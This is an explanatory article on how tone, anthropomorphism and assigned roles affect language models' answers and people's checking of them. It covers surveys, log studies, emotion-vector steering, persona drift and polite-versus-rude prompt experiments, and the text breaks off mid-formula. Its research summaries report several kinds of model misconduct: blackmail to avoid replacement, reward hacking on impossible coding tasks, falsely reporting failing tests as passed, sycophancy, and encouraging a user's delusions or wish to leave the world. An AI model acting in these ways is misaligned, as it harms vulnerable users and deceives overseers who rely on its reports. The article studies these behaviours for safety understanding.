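# How Treating AI Models Socially Changes Their Answers and People's Ability to Check Them

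## What it means to treat a model socially, and how often people do

People often treat AI models much as they treat one another. They say please to them, thank them, swear at them and sometimes apologise, and some firms list AI systems as employees. These models are mostly large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people know them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tone of a request can change the answer because it is part of the text the model works from. How people regard a model may also change how carefully they check its answers.

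In an ordinary exchange, an office worker pastes a column of travel expenses into a chatbot and asks it to please add them up. The chatbot's total is £40 too low, and the worker complains a little sharply. The chatbot apologises and gives a new total. The worker, no longer annoyed, clicks the thumbs-up button and closes the window without checking the new total.

Each step in that exchange can affect the one after it. The *answer* depended on the task in the worker's *message*, and possibly on the message's tone. The worker caught the first error and then stopped *checking*. The *rating* went to a reply that contained both a sum and an apology, and a thumbs-up does not show which of them prompted it. If the developer uses such ratings in training, they help shape the *next model*, which will also receive messages that say "please". This is the suspected feedback loop, and it could fail at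 any point. For example, tone might change answers a great deal without affecting later models if raters paid no attention to it.

*Oversight* means people checking, correcting, rating, restricting or stopping AI systems. *Vigilance* is the effort and readiness a person brings to looking for errors, and *over-reliance* is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, as the worker may have done with the second total. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Capitulation* is the more specific act of giving up a correct answer when a user objects without new evidence. The model would have capitulated if the first total had been right and it had produced a new figure only because of the complaint.

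### Tone, belief and role

*Social framing* means addressing, describing or treating a model as one would a person. People do this through their tone, their beliefs about the model's mind, and the role they give it. They often confuse the three when they talk about "being nice to AI."

*Prompt tone* is how polite, neutral or rude the wording of a request is, with the task unchanged. It is the easiest of the three to study, since an experimenter can add or delete a "please" without changing anything else. A user's tone also doesn't commit them to any belief about the model. People thank bus drivers without thinking about the driver's inner life, and they can thank a chatbot in the same way.

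Treating a model socially is different from believing it has human-like properties. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a literature review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), defines anthropomorphism as the attribution of human-like properties, such as emotions or intentions, to non-human entities. It also discusses a broader process, mind perception, which psychologists often divide into two dimensions. *Agency* covers capacities such as planning, self-control and communication, and *experience* covers feeling, pain, pleasure and consciousness. A user can believe a chatbot has a lot of agency but no experience. The two beliefs could weaken oversight in different ways, since someone who thinks a model plans well may check it less, while someone who thinks it can suffer may hesitate to correct it or switch it off.

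The ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, is users' tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify. Fluent language makes this worse, and Freire and colleagues suggest that knowing one is talking to a machine may not be enough to prevent it.

The assigned role is the model's part in the work, such as tool, colleague or employee. Often someone other than the user assigns it, such as a manager or a product designer. A firm can put an AI agent on its organisation chart without believing that the agent has feelings, and its staff need not be polite to it. But a role brings expectations about who checks whose work and who answers for mistakes, so researchers have tested whether the label "employee" changes how many errors people catch. Grammar can also assign a role. Freire and colleagues point out that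 in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb puts the program in the position of a speaker. Once people think of a model as a speaker, an assistant or a companion, they can apply many expectations from human life to it.

These forms of framing can occur separately. The same review includes the term *sociomorphing*, from researchers who argue that people respond socially even to things they do not see as human-like. An experiment that adds courtesy to a prompt is therefore evidence about tone, and one that gives an agent a job title is evidence about role, but neither is much evidence of what people believe about the model.

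### How developers turn text and ratings into a model

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they run an enormous amount of text through a model and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Much of that text records people making requests, thanking each other, quarreling and apologizing, so the model learns patterns such as what tends to follow a rude question or a kind one.

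After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *post-training*, developers train it further on example conversations and feedback to play a helpful character that replies to users, called *the Assistant*. When a chatbot apologises for a wrong total, the apology is part of how that character behaves, and users can learn little from the apology alone about why the total was wrong.

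Part of the feedback comes from *preference data*, records of which outputs people chose or rated higher. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks one, or clicks a thumb up or down. People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people will rate highly. It gives every answer a score. In the usual set-up, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

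1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two answers have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to choose either one. If one answer scores a point higher, the predicted chance that a person chooses it is about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until the predicted chances fit the choices people made. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

The formula has no separate term for accuracy, so anything that influences raters can change the score. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally correct answers and choose the warmer one 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the warmer answer about 0.4 points ahead, and the next round of training pushes the language model towards warmth, even though no developer asked for it. Besides human ratings, developers use feedback written by other models, and mathematics and programming tasks where software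 can check the answer. Companies also differ in how they use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Computers as social actors

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply the rules of social life to computers, television and other media. Researchers call the claim about computers "computers are social actors".

Its best-known experiment, by Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney in 1999, tested whether people show computers the same tact they show interviewers. People tend to judge an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks them than when a third party does. Participants worked through a task with a computer and then rated its performance on that same computer, on an identical machine elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less. A second study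 found the same pattern with computers that used a voice.

Nass and Moon later attributed such results to mindlessness. A few cues are enough to trigger *social scripts*, which are learned routines such as thanking, apologising, consoling or blaming. On this account, people can follow a script without believing that the computer has feelings, so their tone need not reflect a belief. The account also applies to the rating link of the loop, because users click thumbs-up inside the conversation with the system they are judging. The office worker was in the same position as the participants who answered on the same computer.

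Evelien Heyselaar reran the 1999 politeness experiment with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that participants no longer rated the computer more kindly when it asked about itself. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once it is familiar. The original result may also have been unreliable, because it rested on small groups. If novelty explains the effect, it should appear with chatbots now and fade as people get used to them. It might last if it depends on conversation, because a chatbot replies to what a person has just written, while a 1990s desktop computer displayed fixed sentences. Researchers could test for the effect directly by having people rate a chatbot inside its own window and outside it. Until then, the 1999 experiment is only a weak reason to suspect that people rate chatbots too kindly.

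### What people report

Polls put the share of British people who are polite to AI at about 70%, but they measured politeness differently. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) gave the share who did so in November as 70% and noted that some people also apologise. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* found that 67% of British adults who use chatbots or AI tools are "always" or "sometimes" polite to them. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported an earlier survey by its publisher, Future, in which 71% in Britain and 67% in America said they were *always* polite. The share of people who are always polite can hardly be as high as the share who are polite at least sometimes, so either Future's respondents understood "polite" more loosely or many of them overstated how polite they were.

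Estimates of how many people are polite to AI models depend heavily on how often someone must be polite to be counted. In a poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, commissioned by the company TripleTen, Talker Research found that 86% say please and thank you, but only 27% do so every time. The pollster YouGov counted people in 17 countries who do so "always" or "often". Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* reports that the share was 32.3% in the United States, close to the bottom of the list, and 55.5% in the United Arab Emirates.

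Survey results also depend on who is counted. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reports that the greeting-card company Moonpig polled 1,500 British adults, and 23% said they thank AI tools, slightly fewer than thank their car's navigation system. This isn't directly comparable with the 70% figure, because Moonpig asked only about thanks and included adults who never use a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows that only about half of American adults use them. If Britain is similar, 23% of adults would be about 46% of users.

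Survey answers suggest that much courtesy towards chatbots is habit or tactics. Among the always-polite Americans in Future's survey, 82% said that it is simply nice to say please and thank you, and the other 18% said they were polite in case of an AI uprising. One of the office workers whom Talker Research polled did not want to get into the habit of rudeness, "even to a robot", in case it carried over. In the Ipsos survey, 36% think politeness makes a helpful output more likely, and 64% disagreed that AI is capable of feeling emotion. The questions about manners and emotion covered different groups, so these two percentages do not prove that the same people hold both attitudes. A minority may have a further reason to be polite. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a poll of 2,000 people, 39% thought that our past behaviour towards AI will one day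 be taken into account somehow.

### What the logs record

Records of actual conversations look much less courteous. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 25 April to 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, the Stanford researchers never read the conversations. Anthropic's software had a language model label each one, and the researchers worked from the totals. For politeness, the model labelled 81.5% of the conversations blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential.

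The classifier's instructions defined "blunt" as terse commands or bare requests, with no softening language and no acknowledgement of the model's output. An ordinary request such as "Convert this table to metric" therefore counts as blunt. The neutral category also lacked conventional courtesies, so the two are hard to separate and safer to combine. Together, they show that about 93% of conversations were neither courteous nor hostile. Another 6% were polite or deferential, and fewer than 1% were rude.

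It is unclear how accurate the labels are. For each set of categories, the researchers labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and compared their labels with the classifier's. Initial accuracy was 56%. They then rewrote the instructions until the classifier got all ten right. This is a sensible way to find bad wording, but the final score is a poor measure of accuracy because they tuned the instructions on the same conversations they tested. If rudeness is as rare in WildChat as on Claude.ai, ten random conversations would most likely include no rude ones. Before sharing the data, Anthropic had also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, which may have included some of the nastier ones.

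Up to a point, 70% of people can be polite even if only 6% of conversations are, because a survey counts everyone who ever says please, while a log counts individual conversations. If every user had a 6% chance of being polite in any one conversation, 71% would have been polite at least once after twenty conversations (1 − 0.94^20). In reality, some people are always polite and others never are, so reaching that share would take more than twenty conversations, but regular users have far more than that.

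If the 27% of users who say they are "always" polite really said please and thank you every time, and used chatbots about as much as everyone else, at least 27% of conversations should be polite, but the logs show a smaller share. Some of the gap may arise because the survey covered American office workers, while the logs cover Claude.ai users around the world. Some may come from the labelling. The classifier gave each conversation a single label, and conversations averaged between 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for the most serious ones, so one "please" at the start could easily be outweighed by the bare commands that followed. The rest is probably due to people overreporting manners they approve of, as is common in surveys about good behaviour. Nobody has the figures to divide the gap among these causes, but the logs are the better guide to what models typically receive, which is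 a bare request.

### Swearing and insults

The share of people who are rude to chatbots similarly differs from the share of conversations that contain rudeness. One in three American chatbot users swore at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude within a year, according to findings from the analytics company Searchable quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Searchable analysed 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026 that users had shared voluntarily, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), although some news coverage calls the analysis a survey. In an actual survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, nearly 70% admitted to having sworn at one, TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports. Tidio's question wasn't limited to a single year, which would explain part of the difference.

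A third of users being rude is again compatible with 0.9% of conversations being rude, because at that rate a user would need about 44 conversations to have a one-in-three chance of a rude one. Searchable's other main figure, 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000 that Americans typed or spoke to chatbots, fits less well. If all of those words fell in the 0.9% of conversations that the Claude.ai classifier called rude, and those conversations were of ordinary length, more than a fifth of the words in them would have to be derogatory, and hardly anyone swears that much. More likely, Searchable's count includes a good deal of swearing that is not aimed at the chatbot, such as swearing about a spreadsheet, while the classifier looked for hostility or condescension towards the AI. The two user populations also differ.

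People mostly become hostile when a chatbot fails them. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that, in Searchable's data, 52% of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misread request. Another 8% came after the chatbot had refused a request or lectured the user. From 12 November 2026, Anthropic's rules forbid sustained and needless abuse of its Claude models.

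Searchable found that users who swore at a chatbot got fewer of their problems fixed. 24 Канал reports that by the end of the conversation, users had got 31% of their sworn complaints resolved, compared with 41% of their calm, clear corrections. The errors remained unfixed in 35% of the cases with swearing and 24% of the calm ones. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the *success* rates with and without insults, which looks like a mix-up with the rates of unfixed errors.) The swearing may have made the answers worse. But anger follows errors, and people are more likely to swear at a problem the chatbot has already failed to fix three times. A calm correction also usually describes what went wrong, while an insult doesn't. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only the tone, because logs alone aren't enough.

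## How the tone of a message reaches the model's answer

A language model receives the tone and content of a message through the same text. Chatbot software joins the whole conversation into one text, the *context*, and splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and any part of the context can shift those probabilities. Adding "please" changes the context and so can change the answer, although the effect may be too small to notice.

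In pretraining, a model learns how emotion shapes what people write and do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. A model predicts such text better if it represents these emotional states, so pretraining favours models that do. But a chatbot's user sees only what the Assistant writes next, so the effect of a rude message also depends on what sort of character the Assistant is.

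### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit it to many earlier writers. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate all kinds of people, real and fictional, and that post-training picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. To illustrate this, they gave the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. The model continued it with David writing a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model needs some representation of David's motives, and on their account it uses the same machinery to produce the Assistant's replies.

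The account would explain why models have some human habits that developers had no obvious reason to teach. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer included the phrases "our ancestors" and "our biology". This is fairly weak evidence, since "our ancestors" is common in articles about sugar and the model could have picked it up there. Claude models also express distress at repeated harmful requests, and the researchers know of nothing in the models' post-training that would directly encourage this.

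Training experiments are more persuasive. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it can start to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This wider change does not appear if the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but a few words of context change what it implies about the Assistant, which seems malicious if it adds a security hole unasked and obedient if it adds one on request.

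Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. Some people think the Assistant is a mask worn by a system with its own aims, while others see the model as a simulator with no aims beyond running the character. Either way, the account does not predict how tone will change an answer. Human text includes both patient and sulky responses to rudeness, and a rude message could bring out either. Researchers have to measure what happens inside a model to find out which.

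### How Anthropic's researchers found emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction can stand for a concept. An *emotion vector* is a direction that stands for an emotion concept, and researchers can measure or strengthen it.

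They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word they had the model write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. That makes 205,200 stories. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each vector is a difference between two averages:

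v(desperate) = average activity on the "desperate" stories − average activity across all 171 emotions.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity that appeared on emotionally neutral text.

A vector made this way might respond only to emotional vocabulary. The researchers therefore ran the model on a large collection of documents that it had not written for the study, and found that each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. In a stricter test, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the amount, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, so that emotional vocabulary could not explain any difference. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026),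 reports that the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose and the "calm" vector became less active.

The vectors differ mainly along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation.) A second dimension, from low to high intensity, correlates at 0.66.

Other researchers have found much the same map in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B before any post-training and obtained 0.72 for the pleasantness dimension, so the map in that model must come from pretraining. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, obtained 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, though the result for intensity was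 much weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. But a map of emotion words is not hard to get, since Hollowell found a good part of it in the model's fixed representations of single tokens, before the model had processed any context. Sofroniew and colleagues also call the map unsurprising. Evidence that the vectors matter has to come from what they do during a conversation.

### From the user's words to the reply

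In most conversations, the user's emotion and the tone of a suitable reply are similar, which makes it hard to tell whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user says "Your last response was completely unhelpful" and that it felt like a waste of time, then asks what the model thinks. The researchers measured the vectors on the punctuation that ends the user's message and on the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

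Across the eight prompts, activity during the user's message and activity just before the reply correlated at only 0.11, so the model was not simply carrying the user's emotion into its own turn. The "loving" vector was more active just before the reply in every case, whatever the user had expressed. The reply to the complaint began "I appreciate you being direct with me" and agreed that the user was right to object, although the prompt contained no earlier response that could have been at fault.

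The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and measured the vectors there too. Activity during the reply correlated at 0.87 with activity at the colon and at 0.59 with activity at the end of the user's message. Squaring these correlations shows that they account for about 76% and 35% of the variation, respectively. The emotional tone of the reply is therefore largely settled by the time the model produces its first word, and it often differs from the user's tone.

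The researchers probably calculated the 0.11 over a different set of emotions or measurements from the other two figures. If all three came from the same data, the user's words and the colon would be almost unrelated, and each would predict the reply so well that together they would have to predict it perfectly, which is hardly believable. The researchers also chose prompts where the user's emotion and the reply's would differ, and the two are presumably more closely linked in ordinary conversations. The separation is still well supported, because a simple echo of the user's emotion could not have produced these results.

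This suggests that the office worker who complains sharply about a wrong total will get a conciliatory reply more often than an angry one. The vectors measure only the reply's emotional content, so they do not show whether the new total will be any better.

### Local activity and lasting context

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors are mostly local, which means that they represent the emotion relevant to the current passage or the one about to come. They found no lasting state, such as a bad mood that persists for the rest of the conversation after an insult. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent the widow's emotions while she is in the scene and may return to the Assistant's own tone afterwards.

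Earlier words can still affect the answer, because the model can draw on the whole context each time it produces a token. In one test, a user married for ten years said things had been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's early layers, the difference between the versions almost disappeared once the wording was the same. In the late layers it persisted through the description of the party, and just before the reply the "happy" vector was much more active in the "good" version. An insult from ten messages ago could matter in the same way, even though no angry state has lasted in between, because it is still in the text and the model can use it whenever it is relevant. Starting a new conversation removes the insult, unless the product carries notes from one conversation to the next.

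### What happens when researchers strengthen a vector

Correlations cannot show that a vector changes the answer. To test that, researchers use *steering*: they add the vector to the model's activity while it is running and watch what it does. For a token with activity h, the new activity is

h + s × N × v,

where v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, N is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and s is the strength that the researchers choose. A negative s weakens the emotion concept.

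Sofroniew and colleagues first steered the model's choices between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone commit fraud. They gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. When they added the "blissful" vector at strength 0.5 while the model processed the words for an activity, that activity's score rose by 212 points on average. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile".

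The more worrying results came from tests of misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It can work out from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 22% of runs. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. Anthropic notes that the released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test, so the figures show the vector's possible effect, not how often users should expect blackmail.

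The other main experiment tested *reward hacking*, which means passing a test by a trick instead of doing the task. The researchers gave the model programming problems whose requirements no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and fell once the trick had passed the tests. Strengthening this vector made cheating more common, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less common. *The Method Actors*, an essay about the study, reports that strengthening "desperate" raised the cheating rate from 5% to nearly 70%.

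Emotional language in the output was a poor guide to these effects. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A user who checks the code only when the output shows signs of panic would miss those cases.

*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the study's finding that the "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors were all linked to sycophancy. Weakening such positive vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher. "Calm" is therefore a poor candidate for a universal remedy, because it reduces cheating but is also linked to sycophancy. Steering stops when the researchers switch it off, whereas training a model to be warm changes it permanently.

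### Steering is much stronger than politeness

In the steering experiments, the researchers changed the model's activity directly, which no user can do. The experiments therefore do not establish that kind words make a model more honest. To establish that, researchers would also need to measure how far an ordinary message moves the same vectors.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose weights anyone can download. They used a vector they call "task badness", the difference between stories of work going badly and stories of work going well. On a programming task with contradictory tests, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting task badness cut this to 39%, and subtracting desperation cut it to 64%. On another task, where the model cheated 41% of the time, adding task badness raised the rate to 87% and adding desperation raised it to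 83%. These results support the earlier finding about desperation, using a model from a different company.

However, the steering dose was large, at 25% of the size of the model's activity. Over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, task badness rose naturally from about 3.8% to 6.1%, an increase of roughly a tenth of the dose. That rise also followed repeated failure at a task, and there is little reason to expect a missing "please" to move the vector as far as a string of failed tests does. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural variation in the vector probably accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

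Some of the effect may not be specific to desperation. Subtracting a vector for nostalgia, which should have nothing to do with failing tests, reduced Qwen's cheating from 97% to 83%, while a random vector had no effect. Results varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the task badness vector reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, neither the task badness vector nor the desperation vector made any difference on one of the two tasks.

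When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted twice as much task badness, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. Someone who saw only the rate of cheating would think the model had greatly improved, but it had become worse for anyone checking its work because it no longer identified its own failures.

Claude may respond to encouragement, but the evidence is informal. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, said in Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot* that "pumping them up a bit" seemed helpful with Claude models. Lindsey called this anecdotal and added that users should still tell a model when it has done something wrong. *Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?* informally tested seven tones and found that tone changed how long the answers were and how much the model planned, but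 every answer was correct.

### Whether these are emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of emotion concepts produce patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the qualified term goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they argue that emotions have two main functions, which are to interpret a situation in terms of what matters to the individual and to reorganise how the individual responds. When a person is frightened, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster and their body prepares to act. These changes last through the episode and then fade.

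Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude partly does what emotions do, since its vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. But they doubt that a consistent vector for fear is much like fear, because brain-imaging research has not found a reliable pattern of activity for each human emotion. The same emotion looks different across people and occasions, so a fixed vector looks more like a learned concept of fear. They also say that a model performs the same structure of computation for every token, whatever emotion concept is active. In their view, the vectors alter the output as any other feature of the context might, but don't narrow attention or speed up decisions as emotions can in people.

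Their objection does not depend on models lacking bodies or consciousness. They accept that a crowd can have a collective emotion, because a threat can reorganise what the whole group attends to and how fast it acts. They would accept the same kind of evidence for emotion in a language model.

The vectors are local, which supports the critics' view, since an emotion that lasts only for the current passage is unlike human fear or anger. Their claim that nothing gets reorganised is weaker. The Anthropic results they discuss concern what the model wrote and chose, so they cannot rule out changes in how it handled information along the way. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues later found evidence closer to what the critics ask for. Adding task badness made Qwen abandon honest attempts sooner, and subtracting a great deal of it stopped the model from registering failed tests. These are changes in persistence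 and in the handling of new information, although the researchers had to impose them from outside.

A model's learned concept of anger can change its reply whether or not that concept should be called an emotion, so the dispute over the label matters little for how tone affects answers. It matters more for what users believe about the model's mind.

### Emotional conversations and drift from the Assistant

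The character itself can also change during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as its ordinary self. Subtracting the average activity of the roles from that of the ordinary self gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. Reviewers and consultants lie towards one end, and bards and ghosts towards the other.

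The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones where the user pressed them about their own nature. All three models did this, regardless of which of three AI systems played the user.

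The model's position on the axis depended largely on the user's latest message, and less on gradual build-up than the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the Assistant, while a painful confession or a demand to know what it is like to be an AI moved it away. In one conversation, Qwen had been playing a dealer in inside information and answering unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back towards the Assistant and then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

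Bad behaviour is more likely, but not certain, when a model is further from the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then asked a harmful question, its answer tended to be more harmful if its previous reply was further from the Assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Some replies in emotional conversations were still disturbing. One simulated user believed they were awakening an AI, and their family was worried. Qwen told them they were "touching the edges of something real". It promised another user, who was withdrawing from other people, that it would be with them forever. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise an emergency.

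To test whether the drift helped cause such replies, Lu and colleagues prevented it. Their method, *activation capping*, replaces the activity h in selected layers with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position along it and τ is a minimum. If the position is above the minimum, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to the minimum. The researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages, and the capped models suggested contact with other people and stopped encouraging the delusions. In a larger test, in which prompts used role-play to obtain harmful answers, capping reduced the harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

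These experiments are better evidence about subject matter than about tone. A user who confides a trauma wants something different from a user who needs a spreadsheet fixed, so the task changed along with the emotion. The users were also simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time. The results are therefore weak evidence that making the same spreadsheet request in a curt or friendly tone moves a model far along the axis.

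Long coding sessions can also cause drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in such sessions and found that many lost the Assistant's usual manner, especially in their style and how they described themselves. Some changed almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed in up to 1,500 steps. Lu and colleagues had found coding conversations stable, but theirs lasted no more than 15 turns. They also measured the models' internal activity, whereas *ContextEcho* used a judge's scores of what the models wrote. A model that has worked on a program for hours may therefore have drifted even if the user said nothing emotional.

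## Polite and rude prompts: effects on accuracy, length and cost

Unlike steering, tone is something any user can change. Researchers test its effect by asking a model the same questions in different tones and comparing the answers. Most have found small differences on average, and they disagree about which tone works best. The larger differences come mostly from extreme messages, such as death threats, and from polite or rude wording that also tells the model how to answer.

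Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions with four options, so software can mark the answers. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% right. Many of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

### Early models did worse when insulted

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. They gave three models 5,700 English MMLU questions at each level. GPT-3.5 got 60.0% right with the politest wording and 51.9% with the rudest. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, little better than guessing.

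Most of this loss came from the rudest prompt. With the next rudest, GPT-3.5 still scored 57.1% and Llama 51.3%. Yin and colleagues note that models may refuse to respond to very disrespectful prompts, and they marked an answer right only if it contained the correct option. Refusals may therefore account for some of Llama's drop.

GPT-4's scores varied much less, and it got 75.8% at the politest level and 76.5% at the rudest. Its best and worst scores, 79.1% and 73.9%, came from neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale. Politeness is unlikely to explain a five-point gap between such similar levels, so the exact wording seems to have mattered more.

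### The claim that rudeness helps

In the best-known result, by contrast, accuracy rose as prompts became ruder. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, used ChatGPT to write 50 questions in subjects such as mathematics, history and science, and put them to GPT-4o in five tones. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs of each set, the average score was 80.8% for very polite prompts, 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude.

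Quiroz-Gutierrez's November 2026 Fortune article, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, still leads with this finding, though it also mentions the small sample and that most users can no longer access GPT-4o.

The insults were milder than in the earlier study, whose rudest prompt called the model a "scumbag". Every prompt, even the very rude ones, also included a standard set of instructions, one of which was "Please answer this multiple-choice question".

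### Why four points on fifty questions is weak evidence

The test had 50 questions, so the four-percentage-point gap between very polite and very rude prompts was a difference of two questions.

The averages do not reveal how many individual answers changed, but an example shows the problem. Suppose that switching from very polite to very rude turned four wrong answers right and two right answers wrong. The other 44 questions came out the same either way, so they are no help in deciding which tone is better. If tone made no difference, each of the six changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of at least four heads in six tosses is

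(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 = 0.34,

where 15, 6 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get four, five and six heads. A result in favour of politeness would have counted too, so the test doubles this to p ≈ 0.69. In other words, if tone had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

No other split would make the result statistically significant. If only two answers had changed, both for the better, p would be 0.5, and further changes in both directions would raise it. In the four-and-two example, a rough 95% interval for the effect of rudeness on accuracy runs from 6 points worse to 14 points better.

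Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless reported a p-value that rounds to zero, because they compared ten runs and not 50 questions. The repeats show how much GPT-4o's score varies when it answers the same questions again, which is very little: every very polite run scored between 80% and 82%. They cannot show whether another 50 questions would give the same result. The variance of the average difference between two tones is roughly

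σ_q² / Q + σ_r² / (Q × R),

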